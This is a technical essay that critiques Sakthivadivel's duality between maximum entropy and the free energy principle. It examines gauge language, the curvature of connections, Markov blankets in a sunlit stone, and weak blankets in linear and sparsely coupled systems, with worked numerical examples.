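According to the third part of Theorem 6.1, a locally ergodic system has an attractor. The proof relies on Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which says that if a system with a steady probability distribution starts in a region of positive probability, it almost surely returns there. But a system can return to a region that doesn't attract it. For example, with J = x²/2 and ordinary noise, the interval from 3 to 4 has a probability of 0.0013. A particle returns there infinitely often, but each time it soon leaves because the drift carries it back towards zero.

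If a hard wall surrounds A, a system inside A stays there by definition. But a density that assigns no probability to the outside doesn't determine whether a system that starts outside would enter A. Theorem 4.3 gives a simpler and better argument for an attractor. When the constraint acts as a potential, the particle drifts towards low J, and noise keeps it spread around the minimum. Sakthivadivel's picture of a funnel guiding paths towards the centre is accurate for a bell curve, but it requires assuming the drift, which doesn't follow from the density.

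### Whether the constraint is a gauge

The words "slope", "potential" and "contour" are enough to express everything so far. Using gauge language adds the claim that J is a free choice of description, like a choice of coordinates. Ramstead and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, where one can change a particle's complex phase arbitrarily without affecting the action, the quantity from which the equations of motion follow.

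Adding a constant to J has no observable effect, because Z absorbs it, but any other change is observable. For example, changing J from x²/2 to x² reduces p(1)/p(0) from 0.607 to 0.368, and enough data would distinguish the two distributions.

Sakthivadivel answers that the action, here the constrained entropy, is invariant under a change of gauge, while the density is covariant, meaning that it changes with the gauge. If we add a function χ to J and multiply p by exp(−χ), the sum ln p + J stays the same, so the condition for a maximum keeps its form. But the action averages that sum using p, which has changed, so the action is not invariant. With λ = 1, for example, changing J from x²/2 to x² lowers the maximum of the entropy minus the average of J from 0.919 to 0.572, and lowers the entropy alone from 1.419 to 1.072.

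Sakthivadivel also argues, more loosely, that the constraints are a gauge symmetry because maximum entropy describes a large class of systems and one can choose the constraints freely to get a particular system. By this standard, many other free choices in physics would count as gauge symmetries. Newton's second law has the same form for every potential, but swapping one potential for another describes a different physical situation, and physicists would not call the swap a change of gauge. The April paper itself says that J is at once an observable, a potential and a free choice of gauge, and that this complicates the physical interpretation. Sakthivadivel replies that the roles depend on context and that the theory only has to look like a field theory, without being one, which is a reasonable defence of an analogy but does not support the claim that the constraints are a gauge symmetry.

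The other difficulty is curvature. A connection has curvature if the effect of transport depends on the path. This one has none, because its gauge field is the gradient of a single function. With J = (x² + y²)/2, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) multiplies p by 0.368 whichever route is taken, and going round a closed loop leaves p unchanged. If transport did depend on the path, no density could obey the transport equation. For example, if we replaced ∇J with the field (−y, x), the route through (1, 0) would multiply p by 0.368 and the route through (0, 1) would multiply it by 2.718.

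Gauge theory adds little when the connection has to be flat. In electromagnetism, the electric and magnetic fields that push on a charge are the curvature of the connection. Theorem 6.1 describes the pull towards the expected state as a gauge force, and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* repeats this description four years later. But a flat connection has no curvature, so there is no gauge force in that sense, and the pull is the ordinary downhill force −∇V.

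Physicists had met this problem before. Sagawa and Hayakawa proposed a connection between steady states that also has zero curvature, and *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics as a gauge theory* (2011) quotes their observation that "the gauge symmetry does not seem to play any important role". The 2011 paper instead derives the connection from the symmetry. Its gauge is the observer's choice of prior, the distribution that represents having no information.

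A prior makes a much better gauge than a constraint. We include a prior m by replacing ln p in the entropy with ln(p/m). Converting a stone's temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit then changes p and m by the same factor, so the entropy stays the same. We can also move any part of J into the prior. For example, a uniform prior with J = x²/2 and a bell-shaped prior with J = 0 both give the standard bell curve. Adding χ to J while multiplying m by exp(χ) changes neither the constrained entropy nor the density that maximises it, so this is an exact symmetry of the kind Sakthivadivel wanted. The symmetry is modest, because it means only that an observer can treat the same information as part of the prior or as part of the constraint.

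Curvature would be more informative if the gauge field were built from the system's motion instead of its density. In the rotating example, the connection ∇J is flat for every ω, but the average motion f has a curl of −2ω, so a connection that used f in place of −∇J would be curved exactly when the system circulates.

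## Checking whether the result applies, and what it shows

Before applying the duality to a real system, we need to check that the system has a steady state and a Markov blanket, that its synchronisation map is invertible and, for some purposes, that the system is close to equilibrium. Sakthivadivel's stone should be an easy case.

### Running the stone through the conditions

Whether a stone has a steady state depends on the period we consider. Sakthivadivel classifies a stone "at a single point in time" as stationary and a stone over several points in time as non-stationary. Taken literally, the first label would apply to anything, because nothing can change in an instant. It is more useful to read "a single point in time" as a period short enough for the weather to stay the same but long enough for the stone to adjust to it.

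Small stones have such periods, but large ones may not. If heat spreads through rock at about one square millimetre per second, a round pebble 5 centimetres across adjusts to a new surface temperature in about a minute. A boulder 2 metres across needs more than a day, and the weather changes its surface temperature again before it has adjusted.

Size also affects whether the surface temperature can serve as the Markov blanket. The inside of the pebble is almost the same temperature as its surface, so once we know the surface temperature, knowing the weather adds almost no information about the inside. The boulder's surface might be at 20 degrees both in the morning, as it warms up, and in the evening, as it cools, but the rock just beneath is warmer in the evening. Knowing whether the sun is up therefore gives us information about the interior that the surface temperature does not, so the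 boulder's surface temperature is not a Markov blanket.

The synchronisation map is invertible if air temperature is the only external state and warmer air always means a warmer stone. The map may not exist if we describe the weather in more detail, as in the earlier example of sun and wind.

Remark 6.1 of the April paper adds that the framework is informative only near equilibrium, where the net flow of probability is small enough to neglect. It also requires local detailed balance, a thermodynamic condition that relates how likely each small change is, compared with its reverse, to the entropy released into the surroundings. A stone should meet both conditions. But a system far from equilibrium can still have a maximum entropy density. The rotating example does at high speed, where it produces entropy at the rate 2ω², or two million when ω is 1,000. Closeness to equilibrium matters only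 if we want to treat J as the potential that drives the motion.

Two results in the April paper extend the duality beyond equilibrium. According to Proposition 6.1, a system that starts in one steady state maximises entropy at any other steady state. The proof uses −ln p as the constraint, so it would work for any density. Theorem 6.2 says that non-equilibrium systems held at steady state by a potential maximise constrained entropy and minimise variational free energy. Its proof constructs one such system, which fluctuates around a mean away from equilibrium and has a potential that averages to zero. Sakthivadivel suggests a quadratic potential, but the square of a deviation averages to zero only if there are no deviations. The example works if the average is set to the variance instead. The corrected example shows that such systems exist, which Sakthivadivel says is the theorem's purpose,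 but it doesn't show that every non-equilibrium steady state is of this kind.

If the day becomes so hot that the stone melts, Sakthivadivel says, the interior still takes the value we should expect in those surroundings, but that value is no longer stone-like. The blanket states have become surprising, the old blanket has gone, and we need a new model with new constraints. Suppose the stone's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 10, and that it melts at 1,200 degrees. The surprisal is about 6,965 at the melting point, but it is already 5,835 at 1,100 degrees, when the stone is still solid. Nothing in the density marks the melting point, so the modeller has to choose a cut-off.

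Sakthivadivel also divides systems into four classes, according to whether they are stationary and whether they use their active states to maintain their structure:

| | Inert | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | A stone at one time | A control circuit |
| Non-stationary | A stone over a longer period | A living thing |

The theorems cover the top row. For the bottom row, Sakthivadivel proposes maximising entropy again whenever the constraints change, and concedes that the free energy principle applies to the changing stone only "vacuously".

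### Linear systems

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*. They studied systems in which each variable returns towards a fixed value, receives random noise and responds weakly and linearly to the others. They sorted the variables into external, sensory, active and internal states, and allowed no direct influence between the internal and external states. The states of such a system settle into a bell-curve distribution, so one can calculate whether the system has a Markov blanket instead of assuming it.

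Most do not have an exact one. A small example shows why. Let the blanket state b fluctuate by itself, and let an external state y and an internal state x both follow it with strength c:

db = −b dt + √2 dW₁
dy = (−y + cb) dt + √2 dW₂
dx = (−x + cb) dt + √2 dW₃

Neither x nor y influences the other, but both depend on earlier values of b, so they remain correlated when only the present value of b is known. Their correlation is then c²/(4 + c²), which is 0.0025 when c = 0.1 and 0.2 when c = 1. Aguilera and colleagues therefore accept the blanket as an approximation when couplings are very weak.

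The derivation they examined also requires that solenoidal flow not link the different groups of states. In weakly coupled linear systems, this condition holds only if every influence between groups is symmetrical, so that the environment affects the senses exactly as strongly as the senses affect the environment. A stone in the sun doesn't meet this condition, and they note that we cannot expect living things to meet it.

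The free energy principle describes the average flow, which is the average rate of change of a state for a given blanket state. Aguilera and colleagues also argue that the literature often mistakes this for the rate at which the average state changes. Suppose that y has drift −y + 2b and b has drift −b − y, with the same noise as before. When b = 1, y averages 0.2 and its average rate of change is +1.8. But the average y for the current b is always 0.2b, and b is falling at an average rate of 1.2, so the average y is changing at −0.24.

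To see how much this matters, they simulated systems with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, and random couplings of 0.1 or −0.1. They compared the most likely external state for the current blanket state with the path given by the average flow. With a noise level of 0.1 and symmetrical couplings, the path given by the average flow followed a random walk, but the most likely state did not. The result was similar in the most favourable case, with noise of 0.001 and no influence of the blanket on the environment.

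The finding about blankets bears directly on the duality, because exchanging system and environment requires a blanket. The finding about motion is less damaging, because the duality concerns the steady-state density, and the April paper says explicitly that it proves only that particles match the expected state, not that they seek it.

### Replies: whole histories and weak blankets

In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel accepts the mathematics of this critique and replies that the principle offers little insight into linear systems "because linear systems are not interesting". Such systems settle to a fixed average, so they match their environment without tracking it. This defence is awkward for the duality, because the exchange works best for linear Gaussian systems. Another reply, *Particular flows and attracting sets* (2022), analyses the flow of internal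 and blanket states together and finds only a complex relationship between that flow, circulation and the gradients of free energy.

As a remedy, Sakthivadivel proposes applying the principle to whole histories instead of momentary states, which works for blankets. The probability of a history is a product of factors, one for each small step of each variable. If inside and outside never act on each other directly, no blanket variable responds to both, and the noises are independent, then each factor involves the blanket and at most one of the two sides. The product therefore splits into a part for the inside and a part for the outside, so the two sides are independent given the full history of the blanket, provided that they started out independent. If we had a complete record of the boulder's surface temperature, knowing the weather would add nothing to what we could infer about its interior.

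The matching form of maximum entropy is maximum calibre, which maximises the entropy of a distribution over paths. Sakthivadivel sketches a version that fixes only the average path, and assumes independent time steps "for notational ease". But fixing only the average path forces the steps to be independent, because correlation lowers entropy. For two successive normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, the entropy is 0.83 lower than if they were independent. On this model, a stone's temperature at noon would be independent of its temperature a second later.

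A realistic path model therefore needs constraints on how successive states are related. In the rotating example, fixing the average rate at which the path sweeps out area around the origin determines ω. A model of states cannot do this, because the density does not determine ω. Sakthivadivel conjectures that such paths can be read as inference.

The other reply weakens the requirement for a blanket. In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (2022), Sakthivadivel argues that a system needs a blanket only for the variables that define it, and only on the timescale at which we measure them. Fast exchanges with the environment average out. The pebble, for example, adjusts in a minute to weather that changes over hours. Sakthivadivel concludes that, among systems that already have a certain sparsity, the probability of a weak blanket approaches one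 as the number of variables grows.

The argument builds on a result of Heins and Da Costa. When an external and an internal variable do not directly influence each other, they are conditionally independent if and only if the dot product of two vectors is zero. The first vector describes how circulation links the external variable to the others, and the second describes how the internal variable depends on them. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) points out that two vectors consisting mostly of zeros are likely to have a dot product of zero when there are many variables.

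Suppose each vector has three non-zero entries in random places. The probability that two vectors have no non-zero position in common is 0.29 with 10 variables and 0.91 with 100. An exact blanket requires this of every pair of internal and external variables. If 30 of the 100 variables are internal and 30 are external, about 79 of the 900 pairs fail (9%). With 1,000 variables in the same proportions, about 808 of the 90,000 pairs fail (0.9%), so the number of failures rises even though their share falls. Real interactions are usually local and not random, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that large systems tend to have weak blankets and not exact ones.

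Sakthivadivel measures the weakness of a blanket by adding up the dot products for all pairs. As printed, this index can be zero even when there is no blanket, because positive and negative terms can cancel. If we extend the three-variable example with a second internal state that follows −cb, the total is zero, but y is still correlated with both internal states. Summing the absolute values of the dot products would solve this.

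A weak blanket may well be enough in practice. In the three-variable example with c = 1, predictions of x from b alone diverge on average by only 0.02 from predictions that also use y. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard non-equilibrium models, and Sakthivadivel takes its numerical results as evidence that weakened blankets appear there too.

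Finding the blanket is also difficult, because there are about 3.5 billion ways to sort just 20 components into internal, external and blanket states. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) avoids this search by fitting a simpler model that is assumed to have a blanket. This may identify useful boundaries, but it cannot show that a blanket exists.

### The charge of emptiness

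Even if a system passes every check, it is unclear what we learn from hearing that it maximises constrained entropy. As the first step showed, every positive density does so when J is its own surprisal, and a principle that fits every density gives no reason to expect one over another. The April paper presents this flexibility as a strength. According to Corollary 4.2, maximum entropy can approximate any process as closely as we like, given enough constraints, and according to Proposition 3.1, one can always construct a blanket by adding enough hidden variables to it.

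Sakthivadivel largely grants this, calling Proposition 3.1 a "sleight of hand" and writing that the framework, as formulated there, has "nothing special to say about any particular system".

The duality is more informative when the constraints are chosen independently of the density we are modelling. Suppose we know only the mean and variance of a stone's temperature. Maximum entropy then predicts a bell curve, with the temperature within one standard deviation of the mean 68% of the time. If the temperature actually follows a sine wave over the day, it is within that range only 50% of the time, and the stone spends most of its time near the two extremes. The failed prediction shows us that the daily cycle matters. We could add constraints until the density fitted, but the model would then only restate the data.

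Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel replaced *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* with a substantially changed paper on generative modelling, to which they later added a section on empirical validation. Such validation supports the duality only if the researchers choose the constraints before they see the density.

### Accepting maximum entropy

Sakthivadivel says the aim of the April paper is to show that the free energy principle holds "whenever maximum entropy under a particular constraint is true". Anyone who accepts maximum entropy should then accept a simple form of the free energy principle. This is fair, given the corrections and conditions above. But accepting maximum entropy, as Jaynes understood it, commits us only to a way of describing a system, so accepting the free energy principle because of the duality commits us to no more than that.

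Sakthivadivel develops a good defence of the rule itself in *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences* (2025), using the behaviour of large samples. Suppose we make 100 observations, each 0, 1 or 2, and know only that they add up to 50. They could be 50 zeros and 50 ones, or 62 zeros, 26 ones and 12 twos. The second mixture is close to the maximum entropy distribution, and about 150 million times as many sequences produce it. If all sequences were equally likely before we knew the total, we should expect a mixture like the second.

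The paper also shows how unsupported assumptions can make a prediction look better than it is. If we wrongly assume a correlation of 0.5 between what we observe and what we predict, our expected squared error falls by a quarter, even though our predictions are no better.

This argument assumes independent samples, but temperatures taken a minute apart inside a boulder are highly dependent on each other. Sakthivadivel also warns that maximum entropy can give a poor inference if the constraints leave out something important. The paper strengthens the case for maximum entropy, but it does not discuss the free energy principle, so it does not support the step from maximum entropy to free energy.

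### Inference "as if"

Sakthivadivel writes that, for a system that satisfies the duality, "it does not matter whether the agent is truly performing inference", because we are the ones inferring how the agent behaves. Ramstead and colleagues similarly describe the free energy principle as a modelling method, not a metaphysical claim about what things are.

Philosophers have argued that a model's form does not show what the modelled system does. Sakthivadivel cites Mel Andrews's work on "model reification", the mistake of carrying over a model's meaning to a new subject along with its mathematics, and accepts this warning. The shared mathematics is still useful even if the name is misleading, and Sakthivadivel compares the April paper's field theory to phonons, the particle-like units of vibration that physicists use to describe solids.

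Critics of the free energy principle have objected that a flame changes its material too quickly to keep a Markov blanket. Sakthivadivel answers that the flame's constraints still define it. That is a sensible way to model a flame, but without blanket states there is no synchronisation map. The model is then ordinary maximum entropy, with nothing that maps the flame's states to beliefs about its environment.

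Even with a blanket, we can infer little about a system's internal dynamics from its density. Aguilera and colleagues compare the principle to the statement that a population maximises its fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one organism will do next. For example, suppose the stone's internal state returns to its mean at rate 1, while the control circuit's returns ten times as fast but receives ten times the noise variance. The two have the same density, like the slow and fast diffusions compared earlier, but a constant push that shifts the stone's average by 1 shifts the circuit's by only 0.1.
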